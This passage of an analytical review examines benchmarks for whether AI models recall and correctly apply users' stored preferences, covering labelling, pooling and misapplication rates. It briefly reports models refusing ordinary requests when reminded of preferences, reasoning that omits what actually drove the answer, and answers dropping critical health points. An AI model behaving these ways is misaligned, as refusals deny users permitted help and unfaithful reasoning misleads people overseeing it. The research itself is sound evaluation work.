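The third fault remains, because the new benchmarks don't label any documents as right. Instead, one model reads the retrieved passages and writes an answer, and another, Llama 3.3 70B, grades it with PrefEval's checks. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that passed. NV-Embed-v2 is a large embedding model, and Contriever is the smaller one that EPIC uses.

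| Search method | PrefWiki | PrefRQ | PrefELI5 | PrefEval version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2, all passages | 44.53 | 70.22 | 69.86 | 30.88 |
| Contriever, all passages | 40.88 | 68.11 | 69.45 | 27.89 |
| EPIC, step 1 only | 37.26 | 69.00 | 69.18 | 27.89 |
| EPIC, steps 1 and 2 | 52.53 | 82.22 | 85.48 | 61.58 |
| EPIC, all steps | 54.07 | 83.00 | 87.95 | 65.61 |

EPIC beat NV-Embed-v2 by 9.5, 12.8, 18.1 and 34.7 points. The paper's abstract reports the average improvement, 18.8 points, nearly half of which comes from the 34.7-point gain on the PrefEval version.

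Gains in points are hard to compare across benchmarks with different amounts of conflict. The share of failures a method removes is a fairer measure, because the conflict rate v cancels out in the simple score formula. EPIC removed 60% of NV-Embed-v2's failures on PrefELI5, 50% on the PrefEval version, 43% on PrefRQ and 17% on PrefWiki.

### What a better answer shows about the search

Lee and colleagues kept the answering model, its prompt and its settings the same for every method, so that differences would "arise solely from the retrieved content". This is good evidence that the retrieved material affected the answers, but not that the documents were the right ones, since a model can recommend a sensible car from what it learned in training, regardless of which five passages it has just read.

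One of the paper's side experiments suggests that the quality of the documents may matter rather little. When Lee and colleagues raised the similarity threshold in step 1 from 0.3 to 0.4, the store for an average PrefWiki user shrank to about 0.01 megabytes. One embedding takes about three kilobytes, so the store held at most five passages, which can hardly contain good material for all 50 of a user's questions. Even so, 48.2% of the answers passed, compared with 44.5% when NV-Embed-v2 retrieved from all 39,920 passages.

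One possible explanation is that irrelevant passages do harm, and the model received few of them when the store was tiny. A run without retrieval would test this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

Another possibility is that the material EPIC retrieves reveals the preference. The paper doesn't print the answering model's prompt, but the low scores in the PrefEval version suggest that the prompt doesn't state the preference. In the original PrefEval, the slightly older Llama 3 8B followed 85% of plainly stated preferences when it had a reminder, so 31% would be surprisingly low for Llama 3.1 8B if it had the preference in its prompt.

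On this reading, the ordinary search methods could not give the answering model any information about the user, so their scores are a rough no-preference control. These scores would imply a v of about 0.7 for the PrefEval version, 0.55 for PrefWiki, and 0.3 for PrefRQ and PrefELI5. If the model did use the preference some of the time, v would be higher. For example, a score of 70% would imply a v of 0.6 rather than 0.3 if the model used the preference on half of the items.

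The published items in PrefELI5 also suggest that users' preferences conflict only weakly with the answers a model would give without them, even though a model had screened the dataset for this conflict. One user strongly prefers cultural and historical explanations to astronomical or geometric ones, and asks why maps have north at the top. The usual answer is that mapmakers settled on a convention, so a model that wasn't given the preference would probably still give the right kind of explanation. Another user wants mathematical rigour and asks about the golden ratio and the Fibonacci sequence, which already invite a mathematical answer. In PrefRQ, when the larger model gpt-oss-20b wrote the answers, all eight methods that Lee and colleagues compared with EPIC scored between 86% and 90%.

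EPIC's instructions are the most obvious way for the preference to reach the answering model. One of them reads, in part, "it is relevant to your preference of not consuming animal products". A model that read this before answering would have received something close to PrefEval's reminder. In the paper's pseudocode, EPIC gives the answering model only the passages, which suggests that the instructions are used just to find them. But elsewhere Lee and colleagues write that the instructions specify how to use a passage when generating a response. According to the README for their released code, the answering step is in `EPIC_generation.py` and the prompts are in a separate folder, so a reader could settle there whether the model receives the instructions.

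The results for the separate steps are consistent with a reminder effect but don't prove it. Filtering by similarity made almost no difference except on PrefWiki, where it made results worse. Nearly all of the improvement came with step 2, which introduces the instructions. But step 2 also removes irrelevant passages and changes what the program searches, so any of these three changes could be responsible.

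Passages can also reveal the user's preference without any instruction. For example, the passage attached to the instruction about animal products explains that vegans may avoid bone china because manufacturers use animal bones to make it. Suppose the user asks what to cook for a dinner party. The passage doesn't help plan a menu, but a model that reads it may guess that the user is vegan and suggest a lentil dish. The judge would pass the answer, and the search would get credit for retrieving an unhelpful passage.

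A control that skips the search and puts all ten of the user's preferences in the prompt would help to separate these explanations. This is possible because EPIC assumes that the device already has a list of them. If the control scored as well as EPIC, the documents would be adding little to preference following. If EPIC still did better with the same list in its prompt, the advantage would have to come from the documents or the instructions, and running EPIC with and without the instructions would show which.

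### Why a similar text may be the wrong one

An embedding search looks for texts that resemble the question, but a preference can restrict the answer without resembling the question. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PrefEval. A user asks what kind of winter jacket to buy, having said earlier, "I exclusively wear cruelty-free, vegan fashion", which rules out down, wool and leather. The embedding search's top result was another turn, "Got any philosophical advice?"

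That turn has nothing to do with jackets either, and Qin and colleagues attribute its ranking to noise. The problem is clearer in their example from PersonaMem, where a user wants a creative idea for a weekend away. The search retrieved a remark about a singles club with "fun activities", which sounds like the request, instead of one about recording music outdoors, which would have led to a better suggestion.

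These are selected examples, and embedding searches often do find the stated preference, as RAG's good results in PrefEval's longest conversations suggest.

Document search also has trouble with dislikes. "I don't like jazz" is mostly about jazz, so its embedding will usually be close to those of articles about jazz. Adding this embedding to that of the question about New Orleans could steer the search towards the city's jazz clubs. EPIC's model check doesn't fully prevent this, because the model is prompted to judge whether a passage is relevant to the preference, and an article about a jazz club is relevant to a dislike of jazz. An instruction could warn the answering model about the club, but only if the model received it.

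### Labels from probabilities

Qin and colleagues propose a substitute for gold labels that doesn't depend on resemblance. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a tester can measure how much more probable the right answer becomes once the model has read a particular turn:

score = log p(answer | question, turn) − log p(answer | question).

Suppose the right answer to the jacket question is a coat padded with recycled polyester, and a model that sees only the question gives this answer a probability of 0.02. These invented figures, which use natural logarithms, show how three turns might change that probability.

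| Turn | New probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I exclusively wear cruelty-free, vegan fashion" | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| "It gets very cold where I live" | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| "Got any philosophical advice?" | 0.019 | −0.05 |

The first turn makes the right answer 15 times as probable. A turn counts as relevant if it scores above a chosen threshold. Only the vegan remark would count at a threshold of 1, but the remark about the cold would also count at 0.5.

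Qin and colleagues chose thresholds that typically let through five to fifteen turns per question, so the label marks a group of possibly useful turns rather than a single right one. They computed the scores with a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and used them to train a larger model to select turns.

Their multiple-choice results give a rough idea of how good the labels are. On 99 PrefEval questions, an untrained model got 98 right when it read everything the user had said. It got 79 right when it read only the turns selected by the probability score, and 73 when it read only those selected by embedding similarity. If the score had always picked out the preference, its result should have been close to 98. The score seems somewhat better than similarity at finding the preference, but still unreliable.

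Probability labels were more useful for training than labels based on similarity, but only where preferences were harder to find. On PrefEval, a model trained with probability labels got 97 questions right, and one trained with similarity labels got 95. On 194 questions about preferences that users had only implied, the figures were 150 and 133.

The formula only works when the answer is known, as it is for multiple-choice questions but not for the New Orleans question. A tester could choose one good itinerary as the answer, but the labels would then depend on that choice. If the itinerary included a swamp tour, a remark about loving boats might score higher than the one about jazz. Likewise, a page about swamp tours would score higher than an equally suitable page about the Garden District.

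Even with a known answer, the score depends on how often the model would break the preference without seeing it. Suppose this happens in a share v of its answers, and that showing the preference removes those answers and leaves the rest in the same proportions. Each remaining answer becomes 1/(1 − v) times as probable, so the stated preference scores −log(1 − v). That is 2.30 for a question where v is 0.9 and 0.22 for one where v is 0.2. A threshold of 1 would label the preference as relevant to the first question but not the second.

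An assistant in use doesn't have the answer either, so Qin and colleagues' system first scores each turn by how much it raises the probability of the question instead. This partly brings back the earlier problem, since "I don't like jazz" does little to make a question about New Orleans more likely.

### Labels from people

The alternative is to have people read the documents. Nobody can read 6.9 million articles for each question, so search researchers use pooling. They run several search programs on the same question, combine the top results from each into one list, and have people judge only the documents on that list.

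*Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (Yan, Craswell and colleagues, 2022) uses pools of passages from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. One pool held 92 passages for the question "Who is Jaffe?" The method assumes that a first round of judging has removed unrelated passages. Crowd workers then compare the remaining ones in pairs and choose the better answer, which costs nearly 36 cents per comparison. Yan and colleagues call these choices "preference judgments", but they concern which passage better answers the question for people in general, not a particular user's tastes.

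For preference questions, each document in the pool needs one judgement of whether it helps with the question and another of whether it fits the stated preference. The labels for the New Orleans trip might look like this.

| Document | Helps with the trip? | Fits "I don't like jazz"? |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to swamp tours near the city | Yes | Yes |
| List of jazz clubs on Frenchmen Street | Yes | No |
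| Guide to the French Quarter with a chapter on jazz | Yes | Partly |
| Guide to museums in Chicago | No | Yes |

A single label would give the documents on jazz clubs and Chicago museums the same score, even though returning the first ignores the user's preference and returning the second ignores the question. Judges also need a rule for mixed documents such as the French Quarter guide. It could be the most useful of the four documents to a model that has been given the preference and can skip the jazz chapter, but it could lead a model that hasn't been given it to recommend a jazz club.

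Separate judgements can also save work because judges can reuse many of the labels. If a document fits a user's dislike of pickup trucks, it will often fit for all five of that user's questions about vehicles, and whether it helps with a question doesn't depend on who is asking. Judges should still recheck labels when the question changes what counts as a fit.

The work is still considerable. If three search programs each contribute their top ten results for PrefWiki's 2,850 questions, the pools could contain anywhere from 28,500 documents, if the programs always agree, to 85,500, if they never do. At 36 cents each, 85,500 judgements would cost about $31,000 for one judge and one of the two labels. This is only a rough guide, because the price was for comparing two passages. A more realistic start would be a random sample of 200 questions, which would need at most 6,000 documents and cost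 up to about $2,200 per label.

Sampling would also show how many questions have no suitable document in the store. A search program can't find one for those, so a tester should report them separately or check whether the program can return nothing.

A language model could do the judging more cheaply, after people had checked a sample of its labels. It should be a different model from the one that filters documents for the method under test. EPIC already uses a model to decide which passages are relevant to a preference, and if the same model wrote the labels, they would mostly repeat its filtering decisions.

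### Documents that nobody judged

Pooling leaves most documents unlabelled, which is a problem when a new search program returns some of them. Evaluators commonly count an unlabelled document as wrong.

Suppose an older program helped build the pool of judged documents, and three of its five results are right, for a score of 60%. A new program returns two documents judged right and three that nobody has judged. The convention of counting unjudged documents as wrong gives it 40%. If two of those three are right, its true score is 80%, and it should rank above the older program. Leaving unjudged documents out of the count doesn't solve this either, because the new program would then score 100% based on only two documents.

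This bias is likely to be worse for preferences than for ordinary search. If all three programs in the pool look for texts that resemble the question, they will tend to find the same well-known pages about New Orleans, many of which feature jazz. A program designed to respect the preference should look elsewhere, so more of its results will be unjudged. Under the usual convention, it could lose points for results that respect the preference.

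Pools also miss suitable documents that none of the programs found. If the store contains 20 suitable documents and the pool includes four of them, a program that returns those four appears to have found them all.

The best protection is to build the pool from programs that work differently, including at least one that uses the preference and, if possible, a person searching by hand. Testers can then estimate the remaining bias by removing the labels for documents that only one program contributed and scoring that program again. If its score drops sharply, a new program would probably score too low for the same reason. Before comparing a new program with the old ones, testers should have its unjudged results labelled, or at least report the range of scores it could have. In the example above, that range is 40% to 100%, too wide to show whether the new program beats the older one's 60%.

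## Telling a forgotten preference from an ignored one

An assistant that recommends a jazz club to someone who has said they dislike jazz violates that preference, but the failure can happen in four ways, each needing a different fix. The assistant may never have stored the remark, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. It may have had the remark in its input and answered as it would answer a stranger. It may even have written "Since you don't enjoy jazz" and recommended the club anyway.

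Three easy tests help to tell whether the model forgot the preference or ignored it. The tester can ask the model to state the preference ("Which kind of music do I dislike?"), place the user's remark next to the New Orleans question and see whether the answer improves, or check whether the original answer acknowledges the preference.

| Cause | Can the model state the preference? | Answer with the remark beside the question | Acknowledged in the original answer? |
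|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored | No | Improves | No |
| Stored, but not found for this question | Often | Improves | No |
| In the input, but not treated as relevant | Yes | May need a reminder to improve | No |
| Acknowledged, then contradicted | Yes | May contradict it again | Yes |

The second row includes the word "often" because a question about music resembles the remark about jazz, while a question about New Orleans doesn't. The search can therefore find the remark in the recall test but miss it when the question is about New Orleans. To confirm that the search missed it, the tester has to check what is in the store and what the search passed to the model.

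In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this distinction for a simulated user who had objected to an unprompted reminder. Three search-based memory systems stored the objection, but none retrieved it when the assistant next had to decide how readily to contact the user. One returned the old reminder without the objection. With all three, the assistant again chose the most proactive setting.

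### One preference, two questions

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested recall and behaviour on the same 1,000 preferences, 20 for each of 50 invented users. For each preference, GPT-5 wrote a Know question to test recall and an Act question to test behaviour. For a user with a pollen allergy, the Know question might be "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", while the Act question asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. The researchers put the two questions in separate sessions so that neither could influence the answer to the other.

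Each user's history contains about 80 short conversations. In one version, the user states each tested preference as the main point of a conversation. In another, the preference is a side detail, such as a mention of sneezing in an email the user wants polished. In the third, the model has to infer the preference from the user's behaviour.

GPT-5 also judged the answers. An answer to the Act question passes only if the preference seems to have shaped it in a way not seen in the same model's answer without any history. GPT-5 was told which answer was which, but hiding this in 200 cases left 95% of the verdicts unchanged.

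Four of the 16 systems tested were models that read the whole history. The other 12 paired GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with some form of search or memory. The table covers only plainly stated preferences, and some of its figures combine the paper's separate results for five types of preference.

| System | Recalled | Acted on | Acted on, among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, whole history | 84% | 20% | 20% |
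| GPT-4o, whole history | 99% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99% | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini with embedding search | 98% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini with Mem0 | 98% | 71% | 72% |

When asked, GPT-4o could state nearly every preference, but it acted on little more than a third of them. Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on more than twice as many, yet the two models would have scored the same on a recall test. Feng and colleagues write that even the best systems act on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they recall. That figure averages the three ways of expressing a preference, and the best model reached 82% for plain statements.

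In the Mem0 row, GPT-4o mini received short extracted facts instead of a history of about 27,500 tokens, and it acted on 72% of the preferences it recalled, up from 20%. Its poor result with the long history therefore wasn't a fixed limit of the model.

When the preference was only a side detail, recall became the larger problem. In those cases, Claude 4.6 Sonnet could state 49% of the preferences and GPT-4o mini 9%.

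On average across systems, health preferences were the least likely to affect behaviour. GPT-4o mini acted on only 10% of the health preferences it could recall, which could be dangerous for a user with a peanut allergy. But Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 87.5% of those it recalled, more than its overall rate.

Failing the Act test is also less serious than violating a preference in PrefEval, because many of the preferences it tests are just things the user likes. For example, one user enjoys quiet mornings with tea and asks for a small gift to make mornings nicer. Suggesting a candle fails the test, although this user would hardly object to one. Suggesting tea could fail too, if the model also suggested tea without the history. The gap between Know and Act therefore includes missed chances to personalize and some items where the answer without the history already fit the preference.

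### Two models with the same score

Pairing the tests sorts every item into one of four groups. Suppose two models each follow the preference on 40 of 100 items.

| | Model A: followed | Model A: not followed | Model B: followed | Model B: not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 39 | 56 | 36 | 9 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 4 | 4 | 51 |

Models A and B both score 40, but A recalls 95 preferences and follows 41% of them, while B recalls only 45 and follows 80%. If a better memory let both models recall every preference, and they kept following recalled preferences at the same rates, A's score would rise to 41 and B's to 80. If training or a reminder instead made both models follow every preference they already recall, A would score 96 and B only 49. A developer who saw only the two scores of 40 might well try to fix the wrong problem.

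The bottom left cell of such a table counts the preferences a model followed but did not recall, which helps show how often it passes by luck. In Feng and colleagues' results for plain statements, GPT-4o mini with the whole history recalled 837 preferences and acted on 167 of them (20%). It failed to recall the other 163, yet the judge found that it had acted on 31 of these (19%). Being able to state a preference made almost no difference to this model's behaviour, so many of its passes may have come from chance or from other details in the history.

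Comparing a model's answers with and without the stated preference, while keeping the rest of the history, could show whether the model forgot the preference or ignored it. Feng and colleagues compared answers with and without the entire history, so they can't separate the effect of one preference from the effect of everything else the user said.

### Where recalled preferences get lost

Feng and colleagues then took the 722 cases in which GPT-4o mini with Mem0 had recalled a preference without acting on it. They first inserted the original conversation next to the Act question. If the answer now passed, they classified the case as a retrieval failure. If it still failed, they replaced the conversation with a bare sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They classified the case as a comprehension failure if the new answer passed and as an application failure if it didn't.

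| How the user expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 273 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Side detail | 168 | 11% | 70% | 19% |
| Inferred from behaviour | 281 | 25% | 61% | 14% |

For plain statements, search was the most common culprit, even though the same system had found the preference when asked about it directly.

The label "comprehension" is doubtful for plain statements such as "every spring I get hay fever from pollen." The model may have understood the remark but not connected it with the picnic, so some of these failures are probably failures of initiative. Placing a bare sentence about the user beside the request also suggests that the fact matters, so the sentence works partly as a reminder.

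The causes of error differ in other memory benchmarks. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of the errors across three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents fill in the details of a task from memory, failed retrieval remained the largest category of error even for strong systems. The tasks differ too much to treat either result as a general rate, so a developer needs to break down the errors in their own system.

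### PrefEval's errors after ten turns

Zhao and colleagues looked for the causes of PrefEval failures in the wording of the failed answers, using their judge's four error types. They did this for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral 8x7B after ten turns of filler. PrefEval has no question that asks the model to recall the preference.

Without extra prompting, most failures were preference-unaware violations, meaning ordinary recommendations that broke the preference and didn't mention it. Prompting made these rarer, and more of the remaining failures were contradictions, invented preferences or unhelpful answers. Claude 3 Sonnet's unhelpful answers were often refusals.

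These side effects look worse in a chart of error types than they were in practice, because prompting removed most of the failures. Mistral 8x7B failed on 85% of items without help and on 7% to 19% with the reminder and the other methods. Claude 3 Sonnet failed on about 1% with a reminder, so if half of those failures were contradictions, contradictions would appear in about one answer in 200.

"Unaware" is also a misleading label for the results at ten turns, because the judge can detect only that an answer doesn't mention the preference. Claude 3 Sonnet followed nearly all of the same preferences when it had a reminder, so it had not forgotten them in any useful sense.

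The newer errors are better evidence of the cause. A model that is reminded to respect a preference but can't find one may invent one or decline to answer, so both errors suggest a failed search. Both become more common in longer conversations, and RAG limits the invented preferences, which fits this reading. A contradiction suggests that the model found the preference but failed to follow it when writing the answer.

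Better retrieval doesn't guarantee that a model will follow preferences better. When Zhao and colleagues had RAG return ten earlier exchanges instead of five, the results included the user's stated preference more often, but the model's answers followed it no better. They suspect that the extra exchanges distracted the model.

Li and colleagues isolated contradictions more directly. Their preferences concern how an assistant behaves, for example whether it shows its reasoning, and the assistant must select a setting before it replies. In one condition, the researchers told it the right setting. On the five settings that were hardest for assistants to carry out, this raised correct selections from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that largely or fully matched the setting rose only from 24% to 59%. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning, then gave three reasons under the heading "Why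 that day:". Better memory can't fix that kind of failure, because the assistant already had the preference and had selected the right setting.

### When the recall question gives the answer away

Asking about a preference can change the behaviour under test. If the tester asks "Which kind of music do I dislike?" and then asks for a New Orleans itinerary in the same conversation, the model's reply, "jazz", appears just above the second request. Reversing the order doesn't help much, since the itinerary may then influence the model's answer about the preference. The safest method is to copy the conversation and ask one question in each copy, much as Feng and colleagues did with separate sessions.

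Even with separate copies, a question's wording can help the model answer. The Know question "Do I enjoy VR-based gaming experiences?" names the preference and suggests that the answer is yes. Without any history, the four models passed fewer than 3% of the Know questions, so they weren't agreeing blindly. But a model with dozens of personal conversations in its input might agree more readily. A tester could measure this by including questions about things the user never mentioned.

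A wrong answer to the recall question doesn't prove that the model forgot the preference, either. When preferences appeared only as side details, Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed to recall 510 of them, but the judge found that it had acted on 178 (35%) of those. Some of these passes are probably luck. In others, a remark about sneezing may have steered the model towards an indoor venue even though it wouldn't say that the user had an allergy.

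### Silence about a preference

A preference can also affect an answer that doesn't mention it. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models everyday questions about matters such as health, money and safety, with and without a saved note that the user prefers short, simple answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the note raised the share of answers missing a critical point from 16% to 64%. The other four models also left out more. Depending on the model, 78–96% of the answers with such a gap gave no sign of it, so an acknowledgement check would have missed most of the preference's effect.

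Reading a model's reasoning, where it is available, isn't enough to tell whether the model forgot a preference or ignored it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models cues about a user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative, before asking about contested questions. The answers often followed the cue even though the reasoning contained no decision to do so. This was more common when the cue came from a tool, as a stored memory might, than when it was in the user's message. The researchers also asked 11 of the models to identify the outlook from the cue alone. Each was more than 80% accurate, so misunderstanding the cue can't explain most of the omissions.

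Comparing answers with and without the preference tests its influence better than looking for a mention of it, but requires repeated runs. Suppose a model recommends a jazz club in 18 of 20 answers when the user hasn't said they dislike jazz and in 9 of 20 when they have, and never mentions the user's taste. The remark has clearly had an effect, although nine answers still violate the preference and a judge would label all nine "unaware".

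## Including cases where the stated preference should not decide the answer

The right answer to every PrefEval question uses the user's preference, so a model that applied every preference to every request would lose no marks. Suppose the user who dislikes jazz asks for help with a school essay on Louis Armstrong, or with planning a birthday in New Orleans for a father who loves brass bands. The user still dislikes jazz, but that shouldn't decide either answer. To catch a model that applies preferences where it shouldn't, a test needs questions whose correct answer doesn't use the preference.

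### Two rates instead of one

*BenchPreS* includes both kinds of item and scores them separately. For each preference and task, a gold label g is 1 if the answer should apply the preference and 0 if it should hold it back. A judge then records z = 1 if the preference shows in the answer and z = 0 if it doesn't. The appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that the model applied:

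AAR = (cases with g = 1 and z = 1) / (cases with g = 1).

The misapplication rate is the same fraction for the unsuitable ones:

MR = (cases with g = 0 and z = 1) / (cases with g = 0).

Four imaginary models show how the rates work together.

| Model | AAR | MR | AAR − MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies every preference | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Applies none | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
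| Applies only the suitable ones | 100% | 0% | 100 |

A test made only of conflicts measures only AAR, so a model that applies every preference scores the same as a perfect one. The difference between AAR and the rate at which a model applies unsuitable preferences separates the two. This difference is zero for any model that applies preferences equally often whether or not they suit the task. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to assess diagnostic tests.

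A tester should report both rates, because two models with the same difference can fail in different ways. A model with rates of 90% and 50% has the same difference as one with 50% and 10%, but the first will put jokes into formal letters and the second will often ignore what the user asked for.

### Jokes for the loan officer

BenchPreS has ten invented users. Each has a memory of about 152 entries, five of which are preferences about how an assistant should write: a role to play, a style, a tone, a habit such as using emojis, and a nickname. The model has to write 39 formal messages for each user, such as a loan application to a bank or an explanation of a tax discrepancy, and use only the preferences that suit the message. If a user likes both bold text and humour, for example, a letter to the tax office should use bold text but leave out the jokes. This gives 1,950 judgements, one for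 each preference in each message. On average, 3.3 of the five preferences don't suit the task, so about two-thirds of the judgements test whether the model leaves out a preference that doesn't fit.

Three of the paper's authors labelled the cases independently and kept only those on which all three agreed, which removed 5.7% of the candidate preferences. They had already cut the list of tasks from 49 to 39, dropping ones like negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. Because all three agreed on the remaining cases, a model's errors on them are hard to excuse. But the error rates are weak evidence of how models handle a message to a friend, where three people might well disagree about whether to use an emoji.

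The judge, DeepSeek-R1, detected whether a preference showed in a letter, which is a fairly easy task, and agreed with a human annotator on 88.67% of 300 outputs. The table gives results for six of the ten models. For four of them, it also shows the difference after the researchers added an instruction to include only preferences appropriate to the task.

| Model | AAR | MR | Difference | Difference with the added instruction |
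|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.69% | 86.48% | 2.2 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.63% | 61.15% | 26.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.93% | 52.99% | 34.9 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.33% | 40.95% | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 82.85% | 84.62% | −1.8 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 49.77% | 38.49% | 11.3 | – |

Forgetting can't explain these results, since every model could list the preferences when asked. The paper says that models that apply more of the suitable preferences consistently apply more of the unsuitable ones too. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral 7B fit this pattern well, but six of the ten models have an AAR between 86% and 89% while their MR ranges from 41% to 86%. The stronger models differ almost entirely in how often they apply unsuitable preferences. Judge errors may explain part of the clustering in AAR, because if the judge misses a tenth of the preferences that models apply,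 no model can score much above 90%.

Models had the most trouble suppressing nicknames and emojis, and one signed a message to an insurance agent "Rambo". GPT-5.2 did much better at dropping an unsuitable role or style, such as writing as a comedian. Misapplied preferences also made some letters less effective. On a five-point scale of how well a letter achieved its purpose, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 4.9 without stored preferences to 3.7 with them. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 4.7 despite a 61% misapplication rate, so a letter can achieve its purpose and still embarrass the sender. Some letters will contain bold headings even without a stored preference, so running the preference judge over the letters written without preferences would give a control for both rates.

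With the added instruction, Gemini 3 Pro's MR fell from 86.48% to 12.80%, while its AAR fell by less than four points. On BenchPreS's mix of items, that means about 950 fewer misapplications and about 25 fewer suitable applications. Gemini also moved from last place among the four models to first. It could evidently tell most unsuitable preferences from suitable ones but hadn't acted on the distinction before the instruction was added, much as PrefEval's models could follow a preference but didn't until reminded.

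BenchPreS's standard prompt probably contributed to this. A model could fairly read its line that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed" as an instruction to use them. The high misapplication rates therefore measure how well models hold back under some pressure to use the memories, as the paper intends, and a product with a more careful prompt might do far better. The wording isn't the whole problem, though, because DeepSeek V3.2 still misapplied 41% with the extra instruction.

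Reasoning before answering did not help by itself. In two model families, it raised both rates. In one reasoning trace, the model listed the user's preferences as requirements and checked them off one by one, including the sarcasm and the school-newsletter format. When the researchers added the instruction about appropriateness, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B overtook the ordinary version on both rates. Reasoning seems to make a model carry out its interpretation of the task more thoroughly.

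### Ignore, support or dominate

A preference can be relevant without deciding the whole answer. Someone who likes spicy food and asks where to eat on holiday would be glad of a spicy option or two, but probably doesn't want ten. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three labels in its benchmark, RPEval, for whether the model should ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. (Feng, Gan and colleagues are not the Feng and colleagues who compared recall with behaviour.)

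| Label | Preference | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Likes Sichuan food | What's the weather tomorrow? | Leaves food out |
| Support | Likes spicy food | Where should we eat on holiday? | Includes spicy dishes among other suggestions |
| Dominate | Is vegetarian | Where should we eat on holiday? | Suggests only places with vegetarian food |

The middle label covers an error that BenchPreS's two rates don't measure. An answer that recommends only spicy food applies a suitable preference, but it narrows the user's choices though the user didn't ask for that. Feng, Gan and colleagues call this a filter bubble.

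By their count, all 3,000 PrefEval items belong under "dominate". RPEval's human-checked set of 953 items has 691 labeled "ignore", 129 labeled "support" and 133 labeled "dominate". A program that always answered "dominate" would score 100% on PrefEval but only 14% on this set. Always answering "ignore" would score 73% on this set, so a single average would be nearly useless, and each label needs its own score.

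GPT-4.1 wrote the questions first and then invented preferences to fit each label. Two people labelled a sample without seeing the model's choice. If one of them disagreed with GPT-4.1, the researchers showed that person the model's reasoning and asked whether they had made a mistake. About 4% of the items stayed in because annotators changed their labels to match GPT-4.1's, and about 4% dropped out because an annotator kept a different label. This standard is less strict than BenchPreS's, where annotators saw no suggested label, but it affects few items.

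The table shows how often people and models chose the right label for a single preference.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

People recognised 86% of the irrelevant preferences, while the models recognised between 6% and 38%. The scores differ by multiples of two points, which suggests 50 questions per label. If so, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ by eight questions on the "ignore" label.

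Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that stronger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, and suggest this is because those models attend more closely to everything in their input. The three larger models fit this pattern, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the weakest of the four, did worst of all. A harder version with three to eight irrelevant preferences at once fits the conclusion better: Qwen2.5-7B rejected all of them in 12% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the results do show that general ability hasn't made models good at ignoring irrelevant preferences.

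All the models in this table were told to judge whether each memory applied, and still did badly. On a collection of failures from a commercial assistant, a similar instruction reduced the share of cases in which a model got every preference right from 48% to 13%. This is hard to reconcile with the large improvements in BenchPreS. Perhaps the norms for a letter to a court are so familiar that a model only needs to be told to follow them. Everyday questions about food and travel may have no such norms, so an instruction that mentions the memories may mainly draw the model's attention to those memories.

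Feng, Gan and colleagues got further by having the model work backwards from the question. Their method, RP-Reasoner, lists possible intentions i and ranks them using

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m),

where q is the question and m the stored memory. The last factor is how likely this user is to have the intention at all. The other is how likely the user would be to phrase the question this way if they had it. Someone who wanted rhythmic music to exercise to wouldn't ask for something to fall asleep to, so a stored liking for strong rhythms shouldn't shape the answer. On the commercial assistant's failures, the method got every preference right in 73% of cases. On RPEval's questions with several preferences it managed only 24%, up from 1%.

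### Asking the people whose memories they are

The gold labels in BenchPreS and RPEval come from outsiders' views of what an invented user would want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked real users which answers they preferred. Its 87 participants created profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and supplied questions they had really asked. For each question, one of three models wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and another with none. The participant then chose between them, without any hint that personalized answers were better.

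The prompts for using memory came in three strengths. The conservative one allowed the model to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer, and the aggressive one encouraged it to use them wherever possible.

| Prompt for using memory | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the one without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Ordinary | 39% | 42% | 19% |
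| Aggressive | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Memory brought no clear advantage, and pushing the models to use it more made their answers less popular. With the ordinary prompt, participants tended to prefer the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they chose the answer without memory about twice as often as the one with it.

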